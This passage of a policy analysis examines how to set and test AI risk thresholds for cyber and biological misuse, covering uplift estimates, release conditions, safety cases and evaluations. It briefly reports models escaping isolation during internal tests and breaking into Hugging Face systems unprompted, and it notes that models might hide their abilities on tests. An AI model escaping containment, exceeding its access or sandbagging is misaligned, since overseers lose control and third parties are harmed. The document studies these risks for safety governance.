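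Language models mostly help with information, while several stages depend on materials and practical skill. Suppose a beginner has a 20% chance of passing each of two stages that depend on information, and a 1% chance of getting through all the practical ones. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.04%. A model that made both information stages certain would raise it to 1%. That is still low because of the practical stages, but it is 25 times the original chance, which could matter a great deal if success would kill thousands.

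The practical stages may also protect less than this calculation implies. If an attacker can try to obtain materials in two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Laboratory automation may eventually turn some practical obstacles into problems that information can solve.

To turn this structure into a number, an analyst would need to know how much a model helps at each stage. For cyberattacks, analysts can check their estimates against breach reports, records of software flaws and attacks on simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in the modern era that all three terms of the formula are guesses. Experts can refine these guesses but have too few real attacks to test them against.

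Each available study supplies part of the evidence. In a 2024 experiment by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, an American research institute, some teams planned attacks with the internet alone and others also had a language model. The quality of their plans did not differ by a statistically significant amount. But the researchers scored whole plans, so the results do not show how much the model helped at each stage. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Anthropic's trials cover more of the process, but other companies cannot repeat them.

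The paper therefore specifies a line that someone could calculate later. Experts would estimate a range for how much the model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine random values from those ranges thousands of times. The model would cross the line if it raised the chance of success by more than a set amount, such as doubling it, in at least a tenth of these simulations. The help would also have to come mainly at the practical stages. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the missing estimates for the EU.

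### Threat models, uplift and expert judgement

Companies have usually placed their lines without such calculations. Many start from a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they would do and what they would need. Meta, for example, starts with an outcome, such as the complete takeover of a well-protected company network. It then describes a scenario that would lead to that outcome and names the ability the scenario requires, in this case solving complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional.

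A threat model identifies which ability matters and gives testers something to look for, but it doesn't establish how much of that ability is too much. It also helps only if it covers the right threat. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that companies concentrate on rare and novel attacks and may miss AI's effect on common ones. A calculation by Anterola and colleagues gives this warning some support. About 73% of the added harm they estimate comes from phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against smaller companies, whereas company thresholds focus on hardened targets and unknown software flaws. The 73% depends on the inputs they chose, however, so it shows that the choice of threat matters but not which choice is right.

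Developers can also draw the line at a certain amount of uplift. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped the figure. Anthropic treated a doubling of participants' scores as a warning sign in its trials on biological weapons. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and with Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97. The trials were small and the figures came without margins of error, so the true effect of Claude Opus 4.5 could easily be above or below a doubling.

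A doubling is easy to state, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance of a successful attack adds one in a million, while doubling a 10% chance adds ten percentage points. To judge whether either increase is acceptable, an assessor also needs the number of attempts and the harm per success. An uplift trial can supply one input to the two-step method, but it cannot replace deciding how much risk is acceptable.

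Both approaches rely on expert judgement, and so does any risk model with gaps in its data. In a structured exercise such as a Delphi study, experts give estimates separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Jackson and colleagues report that these exercises take a lot of time, need an experienced facilitator and can still be biased. Analysts most need the method for unprecedented attacks, but it is also weakest there because experts struggle without data to anchor their estimates.

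Cost limits how often researchers run expert studies. Barrett and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack but ran a Delphi study with human experts on only one. Some researchers now also use language models to simulate the experts, which is far cheaper, but someone still has to show that the simulated answers are reliable.

### Limits borrowed from aviation and nuclear power

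An AI regulator could borrow a limit from aviation or nuclear power, where regulators have already decided how much risk is acceptable, but it would first have to choose what to count. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. If the AI regulator counted conversations instead of flight-hours, a service that handles a billion conversations a year would be allowed a catastrophe every year, while a limit of one in a billion years would be stricter than anyone could verify.

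The methods behind these limits are also hard to transfer to AI. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents down into chains of smaller failures, gave each failure a probability and combined the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues explain that this works when engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system can fail. No such list exists for a general-purpose AI model, because people use it for almost anything. In misuse cases, the danger also comes from people who, unlike faulty reactor parts, change their plans when a defence works.

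Some of the principles transfer better than the numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the rule that operators must reduce safety risks "as low as reasonably practicable". British nuclear regulators apply this rule to risks between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable. An AI regulator could likewise set an upper limit on risk that no model may exceed, and require developers to keep reducing risk below that limit by improving their safeguards.

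European transport regulation uses another principle, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. This avoids choosing an absolute number, but the limit would change with its baseline, like any limit on marginal risk.

### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes a more flexible risk model, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as the quality of AI-written phishing emails, and each arrow shows that one variable influences another. The analyst sets the probability of each state of a node, given the states of the nodes that influence it.

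Phishing provides an example of this calculation. The paper cites an experiment in which an automated system researched its targets and wrote them personal emails. Recipients clicked on the link 54% of the time, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose an analyst believes that half of all phishing emails now come from systems this good. The expected click rate is 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 12%, or 33%. If new evidence raises that estimate to 90%, the expected click rate rises to about 50%. The analyst can also use a click to update the probability that an email came from such a system. If the share is one half, a click raises that probability from 50% to 82%.

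A full network would have many more nodes, covering the number of emails, the attackers' access to models and the quality of spam filters. The final node would represent the overall risk, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. A regulator could require action when the probability of "intolerable" passed a chosen level. An analyst could also change one input at a time to see which AI capability would do most to push the probability past that level, and then set a threshold for that capability.

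The approach has two advantages over the table of ten attacks. Defences appear as separate nodes, so the analyst does not have to assume they stay the same, and new evidence about one variable updates all the others connected to it. However, it needs much more data. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and for AI-assisted crime most of these would be expert guesses. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent how attackers and defenders constantly respond to each other.

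Nobody can yet check such a network against a record of intolerable AI risks, because no such record exists. The paper suggests indirect checks, such as whether the network would have predicted recent AI-assisted attacks from the information available beforehand. Its phishing example shows what evidence an analyst would need, but the paper does not propose a definitive threshold for when a risk becomes "intolerable".

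### Is acceptable risk a technical or a political choice?

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* calls that last decision a "societal, not statistical, challenge". The people who would be harmed by an AI-assisted attack mostly did not choose the risk, while the companies and governments that control it may not suffer the consequences. Public opinion can force safety standards to change, but AI may advance faster than this slow process.

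Koessler and colleagues similarly call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, but want companies to set their own for now. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals to involve the public, for instance through panels that bring together different interest groups.

The argument for letting specialists choose the line is that the choice requires knowledge most people lack. Risk managers already have methods for it, such as cost-benefit analysis and working out an organisation's risk-bearing capacity, which is how much it can lose without endangering its stability or long-term goals. Meta and Anthropic have both referred to weighing benefits against risks. But a company could survive a disaster that kills other people, so its risk-bearing capacity is the wrong measure of how much risk the public should accept. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly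 when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to price.

Even if the public chooses the limit and specialists only calculate the risk, the calculations contain value judgements. Specialists who make those judgements without telling anyone are making part of the political choice. For example, the $500 billion baseline counts spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property. Under the proposed biological line, a one-in-ten chance of doubled danger would be enough to act on. Expected harm gives equal weight to a certain loss of $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, though many people would pay more to avoid the second.

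Politicians can also set a line badly if they ignore how harm is measured. If a law capped AI-related harm at $1 billion without saying whether the cap applied to one incident or a whole year, it would leave the most important decision to whoever calculated the harm.

Another option is to prohibit the worst outcomes outright, as the treaties on chemical and biological weapons do, rather than set an acceptable probability for them. Touzet and colleagues, whose work Jackson and colleagues review, suggest combining the two approaches, with firm guarantees against events society considers categorically unacceptable and probabilities for everything else. This removes the need to agree on an acceptable chance of catastrophe, but a developer would have to guarantee that the event could not happen, and the current evidence on biological weapons is too limited to support even an estimate of the risk.

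## Should one line apply to every model?

A rule about dangerous capabilities has three parts, each of which can be the same for every model or vary between models. The line is the level of ability that triggers the rule, such as being able to break into a defended company network without human help. The test checks whether a model has that ability. The response is what the developer must do if it does.

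People who accept a universal red line can still disagree about what safeguards crossing it should require. They might agree that a particular hacking skill is dangerous in any model, but disagree about whether a developer that keeps its model in-house needs the same safeguards as one that publishes the weights.

Existing proposals differ in how much they standardize across models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, defines its tiers by the same abilities for every model it covers, but the safeguards depend on how capable the model is and how OpenAI releases it. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would standardize more of the safeguards too. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards that each level requires.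 Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose two boundaries. One marks the capability that nobody should build or deploy, and the other determines who may use the capabilities below it.

### The case for one line

A company suffers the same damage whichever developer built the model that broke into its network, so the harm gives no reason to allow one developer's model more hacking skill than another's. This is a good argument for holding all developers to the same line. It is a weaker argument for treating all releases alike, because the number of break-ins also depends on whom the developer allows to use the model.

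A shared line also lets outsiders compare models. Suppose one company reports that its model does not remove "existing bottlenecks" to cyberattacks, and another reports that its model adds no harm "at severe scale". Nobody can tell from these statements which model is more dangerous. If both had to report how often their models completed the same simulated attack, an auditor could repeat the test and compare the results. Anterola and colleagues argue that, without such comparisons, a company can release a model quickly or widely while claiming to be as careful as its competitors.

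Competition makes the problem worse. If one developer takes three months to build safeguards for a new model while a rival with a looser threshold releases an equally capable model immediately, the first developer loses customers. Its safeguards also protect the public much less than they should, because criminals can use the rival's model instead. The first developer then has a reason to loosen its own threshold next time.

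The companies recognise this. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind's statement that its framework protects society only if other developers provide similar protection. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities and for compatible international methods of measuring those capabilities. A common line would remove the advantage a developer gains from looser wording, provided that developers could not ignore it.

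A common line is also harder to reinterpret. A developer that writes its own line also interprets it, often with a finished model and a launch date already set. Anthropic may have been right to reject the literal reading of its novel-weapons threshold for Claude Opus 4.7, but no outsider had the authority to overrule it. A common line does not fully solve this, because rivals might welcome a loose reading that benefits them too. Someone outside the industry would still have to settle disputes about the wording.

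The main drawback of a universal line is that a mistake in it affects everyone. If the line is too high, every developer that follows it acts too late. A single well-known test also gives every developer the same target to train for, so models may get better at the test without improving much at the ability it is meant to measure.

### The case for tailoring

The same ability does more damage when more people can use it. In the cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues, the release multiplier ranges from almost zero for internal use to 2 for downloadable weights. A developer that offers a strong model to fifty vetted hospitals can reasonably object to a rule that treats it the same as a developer that offers the model to everybody.

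A model's tools matter too. OpenAI defines its top cyber tier in terms of a "tool-augmented model", because a model may fail at an attack when it can only write text but succeed when it can run commands and scan networks. Toh and Jain rate autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other AI agents or change how it is deployed. They would restrict access to systems at levels 3 and 4 more tightly, even when skill tests alone suggest a lower tier.

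A single line for every model can account for tools if the rule says that a model crosses it by having the specified capability with any tools an attacker could realistically connect. A developer that tests a model without tools and then sells it with a full set of them has tested a weaker system than the one it sells.

Specialised biological models are a harder case. A chatbot can talk a beginner through laboratory work, while a biological design model may only propose new proteins or genetic sequences, which are of little use to a beginner but might help an expert create a new threat. Toh and Jain argue that systems specialised for such fields need tighter control than general models of equal capability because the worst possible outcome is more severe. They assign each system to the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety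 record. A design tool with modest capabilities could therefore face restrictions because of its field alone.

That precaution has a drawback, since the same tool may help to design vaccines. It is easier to justify when nobody has a good test of what the tool can do. When a good test exists, two universal lines can serve the same purpose. OpenAI's framework has one tier for helping a novice make a known weapon and a higher tier for helping an expert develop a new one. A design model might meet the description of the higher tier without ever meeting that of the lower one. It does not need its own line, though it does need a different test because it cannot answer written questions.

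Defences also change. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage over attackers. A given level of hacking skill will do less damage in two years than it does today if defenders use this period to repair old software, but it could do more if they waste it. A fixed line could therefore become too strict or too lax. But better defences affect every model at once, so they are a reason to revise the line regularly for all models, not to set a different one for each.

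Some red lines already shift as defences change. OpenAI's line refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning ones that are well protected by the standards of the day, so a model needs more skill to cross it as ordinary networks improve. A line based on a specific simulated network stays the same until someone replaces that network.

The best case for tailoring applies to safeguards, because they can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system checks every token, or small piece of text, that a model processes. The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to computing costs. Using it on every model, including those too weak to hack anything, would add that cost for little extra safety.

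### One model under four release conditions

OpenAI's Astra shows which parts of a rule depend on the release condition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, identifies Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help.

The same line applies when GPT-6 Astra is used only inside OpenAI, because the model has the same ability before any customer can use it. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at High. At Critical, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions of the model, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its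 developers intend, before staff could use it.

These measures address the risk that a model causes harm on its own, which the release multiplier leaves out. The multiplier is close to zero for internal use because outside criminals have almost no access. But during OpenAI's internal cyber tests in 2026, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

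**Vetted access.** Suppose OpenAI now offers Astra only to approved security companies. The red line stays the same, but OpenAI needs safeguards on users as well as on the model. It has to check who its customers are, record what they do and be able to cut them off. Toh and Jain would require these measures for all use of the most capable systems, so that every use can be traced to someone accountable.

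OpenAI might also let these customers request attacks that it would refuse to show the public, because they need to test their own defences. Fewer people would then have access, but each could use more of the model's ability. A rule based only on capability doesn't distinguish these customers from the public, so the safeguards have to reflect the difference.

Once a model is offered as a public service, its safeguards must withstand anyone who can open an account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to resist jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had people inside and outside the company try to defeat the safeguards. If a safeguard fails, OpenAI can still block the user, repair the fault or withdraw the model.

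**Downloadable weights.** If OpenAI published Astra's weights, the same red line would apply, but the company would have few ways to respond if the model crossed it, because it could not monitor, repair or recall the copies. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not solve this, since others can remove that training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

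If no adequate safeguard still works once a model's weights are published, a capability threshold acts as a red line for releasing the weights, even though the developer may still sell access to the same model.

The test has to change as well because, as Toh and Jain point out, an evaluation of the published model does not carry over to the versions others make from it. Further training can add skills as well as remove refusals, so a model that falls just short of the line may cross it after someone trains it on hacking exercises. A rule-maker can allow for this with a larger safety buffer between the test trigger and the line. If the line were completing all 32 steps of a simulated attack, the trigger could be 28 steps for a public service and 20 for open weights, to use invented figures.

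In all four cases, the line stays fixed because it describes an ability. If the rule-maker fixed the amount of harm instead, the line would move, because a higher release multiplier would lower the capability a developer could release. Both approaches can forbid publishing Astra's weights while allowing vetted access. Fixing the harm requires estimating attacks and damage, which is uncertain. A rule-maker who fixes the capability must still judge which safeguards are good enough, and that judgement can implicitly depend on the same estimate.

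### Does every model need the same test?

Giving every model the same test can understate what some of them can do, and so hold those models to a looser standard. Suppose testers give two models the same instructions and hacking software. The first completes a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, and the second in only one, because it keeps misusing the software. After engineers spend a week adapting the tools to the second model, it succeeds eight times. The identical test ranked the more dangerous model lower, even though an attacker could adapt the tools in the same way.

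The numbers are invented, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* recognises the problem. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people may later find better tools and techniques. Users can then get more capability from the model even if its weights stay the same.

A universal line therefore needs a common standard of effort more than a common set of prompts. The rule could specify the task, the defences, the threshold success rate, and the minimum staff time and computing budget. Testers would then choose the prompts and tools that suit each model. This makes results slightly harder to compare and gives a developer that wants a low score more opportunity to choose weak prompts and tools. An outside tester with the same budget could check whether the developer had really tried.

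### Absolute and relative lines

The line discussed so far is absolute, because it depends only on whether a model has a certain ability. A relative line depends on what other models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those whose performance is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". The paper uses this definition to decide which systems need independent audits, not which are dangerous.

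A relative line has advantages for that purpose. Nobody has to know in advance where danger begins. Auditors can concentrate on the leading models, where new abilities are likely to appear first, and lawmakers do not have to change a number every time the technology improves.

As a limit on danger, however, it can be too strict or too lax. In an invented example, the best model scores 50 on some test in January 2027, 80 in January 2028 and 95 in January 2029, and models become dangerous at 60.

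| Date | Best model's score | Score needed to be within a year of the best | Is a model scoring 70 covered? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| January 2028 | 80 | 50 | Yes |
| January 2029 | 95 | 80 | No |

The model scoring 70 is dangerous on both dates, but by 2029 the relative line no longer covers it. If its weights are public, anyone can still download it. In January 2028, the relative line also covers a model scoring 55, which is below the dangerous level. This error is less serious, because auditing that model might waste some effort, while missing the model scoring 70 could leave a dangerous system without oversight.

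Relative lines also work poorly for specialised models. A biological design tool may surpass the best chatbot in the one ability that matters, even if it is years behind in general ability.

A line can refer to another model without being relative in this sense. Constantin reports that OpenAI requires its new monitoring during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for all models "at Sol capability and above". This line is absolute because GPT-5.6 Sol's capability stays the same when a rival releases a better model. OpenAI can run Sol on any new test and compare its results with those of other models.

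Comparing a new model with Sol is easy when the new model is better at everything. If it is better at biology and worse at hacking, someone has to decide which ability counts. Outsiders also need access to Sol to check the result, and they may lose that access if the company withdraws Sol. Limits based on training compute or pretraining loss don't need a reference model, but they are less informative about specific skills.

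Toh and Jain combine the two approaches. Their most restricted tier covers systems "at or near the frontier", which is a relative description, but they also want a fixed ceiling that no system may exceed. This division makes sense if the relative line only decides who receives extra scrutiny, because a dangerous old model needs just as much control after stronger ones appear.

### What experts thought in 2024

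The survey by Schuett and colleagues is the broadest evidence on what specialists want. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, the researchers invited 379 people to respond to 98 statements about thresholds, grouped under 13 questions. They drew 268 people from the expert network of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and 111 from AI researchers outside it. The survey had 166 participants, 116 of whom completed it.

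Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or said they did not know. Among those who gave their sector, between a fifth and just over a quarter came from each of academia, government, business and civil society. The sample leaned towards a few countries, with 31% of respondents living in the United States, 16% in the United Kingdom and 14% in France.

| Statement, shortened | Mean agreement |
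|---|---:|
| Countries should set thresholds in similar ways where possible | 1.14 |
| Different types of capability need different capability thresholds | 1.06 |
| Different types of capability need different red lines | 0.97 |
| There should be several tiers of capability thresholds | 0.90 |
| Open models need separate thresholds: private sector | −0.42 |
| Open models need separate thresholds: everyone else | 0.52 |

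Respondents clearly supported international harmonisation, but the statement was about whether governments should set thresholds in similar ways, not whether every model should have the same threshold. Someone could agree with it and still want every country to have a separate rule for open-weight models.

Experts who supported different lines for different capabilities may still have wanted universal lines. A rule can have one line for biological weapons and another for cyberattacks, and apply both to every model.

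The statement on open models comes closest to that question, and it drew one of the largest disagreements in the survey. Private-sector respondents tended to oppose separate thresholds, while the others tended to support them. The two groups differed by 0.93 points (confidence interval 0.40 to 1.45). Weighting them by their share of the sample gives an overall mean of roughly 0.3, which is mild support at most.

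Even this result is hard to interpret, because the survey defined a capability threshold as an ability together with adequate safeguards. Respondents could reasonably ask for "separate thresholds" if they wanted a lower line for open models, but also if they wanted the same line for all models with stronger safeguards for open ones, and their answers don't show which they meant.

The results are also two years old. The respondents answered before any developer had declared a model at OpenAI's Critical level, and some may have changed their minds since. Schuett and colleagues call the findings suggestive, partly because respondents may have understood the key terms differently.

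### A common floor

A common floor is one compromise between a single rule and a separate rule for each developer. Anterola and colleagues would combine this floor with a shared way of measuring it.

For example, the floor might be that a model crosses the line if it completes a simulated attack even once in ten attempts. A cautious company could act earlier, when its model completes 25 of the attack's 32 steps, but no company could wait until its model succeeded five times in ten. An auditor would run the same test on every company's model, whatever extra rules the company had chosen.

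The floor removes only part of the competitive pressure. The company that acts at 25 steps still pays for safeguards before its rivals do, so it may relax its rule to the minimum. If every company does this, the floor becomes the only standard and has to be strict enough to provide adequate protection by itself. But developers that expect to be bound by the floor have a reason to argue for a lax one.

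Companies also find it hardest to agree on a common line for the most dangerous capabilities. Anterola and colleagues think companies could agree on a floor for cyberattacks at about the level of OpenAI's High threshold, because Google DeepMind's threshold describes roughly similar harm. They concluded in July 2026 that a floor at OpenAI's Critical level was not yet achievable, because neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level.

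A floor can be useful before it is legally binding, because outsiders can compare companies as soon as they agree on a test. Enforcing it would require a body with the power to inspect models and penalize companies. Anthropic already separates the commitments it will keep regardless of what other companies do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, which shows how much a developer's willingness to act can depend on its rivals.

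The experts in the 2024 survey were undecided about a similar arrangement, in which governments would set outer limits and companies would set individual thresholds (mean score −0.03). Their doubts may have been more about who would set the limits than about having a minimum. They supported panels that include governments, companies, researchers and affected people (1.08) and firmly rejected leaving the choice to companies alone (−1.43).

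The American hazard-scale proposal would extend the idea of a common standard from red lines to safeguards. It is based partly on biosafety levels, which laboratories in the United States use to match their precautions to the danger of the microbes they handle, whoever owns the laboratory. A similar scale for AI would stop a company that recognises a danger from choosing weak protection against it. Inspectors can visit the place where a laboratory keeps its samples, but there is no such place once a developer has published a model's weights, so an AI scale would also need to set the levels at which publication is ruled out.

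### A safety case for each model

A safety case covers one use of one model, so a developer can write a separate case for each stage of the model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different protections for three stages: isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against large-scale misuse and misalignment after release.

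A developer can argue in two ways that a public service will not help unskilled criminals break into well-protected companies. It can argue that the model lacks the ability, even with good tools and thorough elicitation, or it can accept that the model has the ability and argue that safeguards will stop criminals from using it. Only the second argument is available for a model like Astra. A developer releasing open weights would mostly have to rely on the first, and show that the model stays below the line after other people have trained it further.

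Now suppose tests show that filters stop 99% of attempted attacks and that monitoring catches 90% of the rest in time. If the two safeguards fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through, so a million attempts a year would lead to 1,000 successful attacks. The true number could be higher, because a trick that gets past the filters may get past the monitoring too.

The developer has described the risk, but someone still has to decide whether 1,000 attacks a year is too many. A safety case can replace a fixed list of safeguards, but the developer still needs a limit on risk. Without that limit, the developer can always conclude that the remaining risk is small enough.

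Safety cases do have an important advantage over fixed rules: they can take account of details that no rule-maker foresaw. They can also have an expiry condition. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. For the public service, a new jailbreak or a more powerful hacking tool could require the developer to make its case again.

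Safety cases are less mature for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star". It says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but that new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes a rigorous case difficult.

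The Hugging Face breach shows how a safety case can go wrong. According to Constantin, OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it. A safety case based on the same estimate would have made the same mistake. OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring of every model at Sol's level or above. It can apply this rule without predicting whether a particular model will try to escape.

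Respondents to the 2024 survey supported having a company prepare a safety case after its model exceeds a capability threshold, with a mean score of 0.97. The threshold then determines which models need a case, and each case determines the safeguards for that model. A common floor could serve as the threshold. If a model completed the simulated attack, its developer would have to make one case for vetted access and a separate, harder one for a public service, and could not avoid either by arguing that its model was an exception.

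## How do tests show that a model has crossed a line?

A developer or outside evaluator follows six steps to decide whether a model has crossed a line. For example, the line might be the ability to break into a company network without human help.

The evaluator starts with a threat model. For example, the attackers might be criminals who choose a mid-sized company and leave the AI model to attack it alone.

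The evaluator then chooses tasks to stand in for the real attack. Anterola and colleagues use three criteria: models must not already score near the maximum, other researchers must have validated the test, and the task must resemble the danger. They rejected Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, mainly because the best models already solve about 93% of it. They preferred The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), even though no independent group had yet repeated AISI's results.

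The third step is elicitation, in which the evaluator switches off the model's safeguards, gives it suitable tools and lets it work for a long time. On The Last Ones, models got up to 59% further when testers raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, and performance was still rising at the larger budget.

Next, the evaluator compares the result with the test trigger. Anterola and colleagues propose a first full completion of The Last Ones as the minimum line. To test for this, the evaluator would have to set the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts in advance. They also want the lower end of the statistical range for the completion rate to be above zero, to avoid reacting to one lucky run. But a single completion already puts it slightly above zero, so this condition doesn't prevent that.

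The evaluator also weighs other evidence, such as similar tests, expert opinion and real incidents, before concluding that the model has the capability, that it does not, or that the evidence cannot rule it out.

### Showing a capability and ruling it out

A single success can show that a model has a capability. If it breaks into the test network unaided, it can break into at least some networks of that kind. The main exception is when something in the test gave it unintended help. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that used progress a different model had already made in the same target. Evaluators therefore need to reset the target between attempts.

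Failure on a test is weaker evidence than success. A model that has the skill might still fail because the testers didn't elicit it well or because of bad luck. For example, a model that succeeds in one attempt in 20 has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but a criminal who made 100 independent attempts with it would almost certainly succeed at least once. A model might also deliberately hide what it can do.

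In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and the model did not complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A later version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

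Easy tests are most useful for ruling out a capability, since any model that has it could pass them. Hard, realistic tests are better for showing that a model has the capability. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and evaluators lose their simplest evidence of safety.

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out from preliminary tests that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in September that it had.

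### Why evaluators leave a safety buffer

A developer that acts only when a test proves the capability will probably act too late. The model may have had the capability for months, or users may find better ways to bring it out. A safety buffer allows for this by setting the test result that triggers action below the red line.

The buffer has to cover the progress models make between tests. AISI measures this progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows about 2.4-fold in six months. A developer that tests its models every six months and wants to act before they can do ten-hour tasks should therefore set the trigger at about four hours.

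Even that might not have been enough. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did substantially better than the trend predicted. AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in these tests, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. A developer using the results would need a larger buffer to allow for attackers who can use more tokens.

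With a larger buffer, the developer pays for safeguards and restricts useful work on more models that are not yet dangerous. The right size depends on how much worse it would be to respond late than early. The case for a large buffer is strong when a model might help someone with a weapon that could kill thousands.

A buffer also requires a test that can measure how close a model is to the line. By the time AISI published its time horizon results, Mythos Preview was solving the six longest tasks in that set every time, even with the token limit. The tests could show that the model had passed a certain level, but not how far past it.

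### What different tests can establish

Evaluators mainly use four kinds of test, and each leaves a different gap between the result and the danger.

| Kind of test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Whether the model has knowledge an attacker would need | Whether a person could put the answers into practice |
| Agent task | Whether the model can do the work itself under the test conditions | Whether it would succeed against other targets or stronger defences |
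| Expert red-teaming | Whether specialists can get dangerous help from the model | How much a novice would gain |
| Controlled uplift trial | How much the model helped the participants | What newer models or more skilled users could achieve |

Question sets are easy to run and repeat, but they are now much less useful for ruling out dangerous biological knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A high score still doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the work with the model's help.

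Agent tasks are well suited to testing for cyberattack ability because a model can carry out the whole attack on a computer. A model that takes over a test network has performed a version of the harmful act, whereas if a model writes a good laboratory protocol, a person would still have to carry it out.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model as a determined attacker might, and judge its answers. They can follow up a surprising reply or notice an error that would ruin an experiment, both of which might be missed in a test with fixed questions. But because they know what to ask and can tell when the model is wrong, they may get much more from it than a novice would, and they cannot measure the difference without a control group.

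A controlled uplift trial can measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, some with only the internet and others with language models too. After statistical adjustment, the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). The models did not help on every task. On a set of long virology questions, the group without them scored 58% and the group with them scored 53%, a difference that could be due to chance.

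Such a trial takes much longer than a question set, and its results apply to the models and people in it. A developer therefore often has to use small trials and indirect tests to decide whether a finished model has crossed a line.

### Claude Opus 4: a capability Anthropic could not rule out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It had ruled this out for all its earlier models.

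The system card for Claude Opus 4 describes an uplift trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only the internet, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed.

| Group | Average score | Compared with control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Internet only | 25% | 1.0 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.7 |
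| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.5 |

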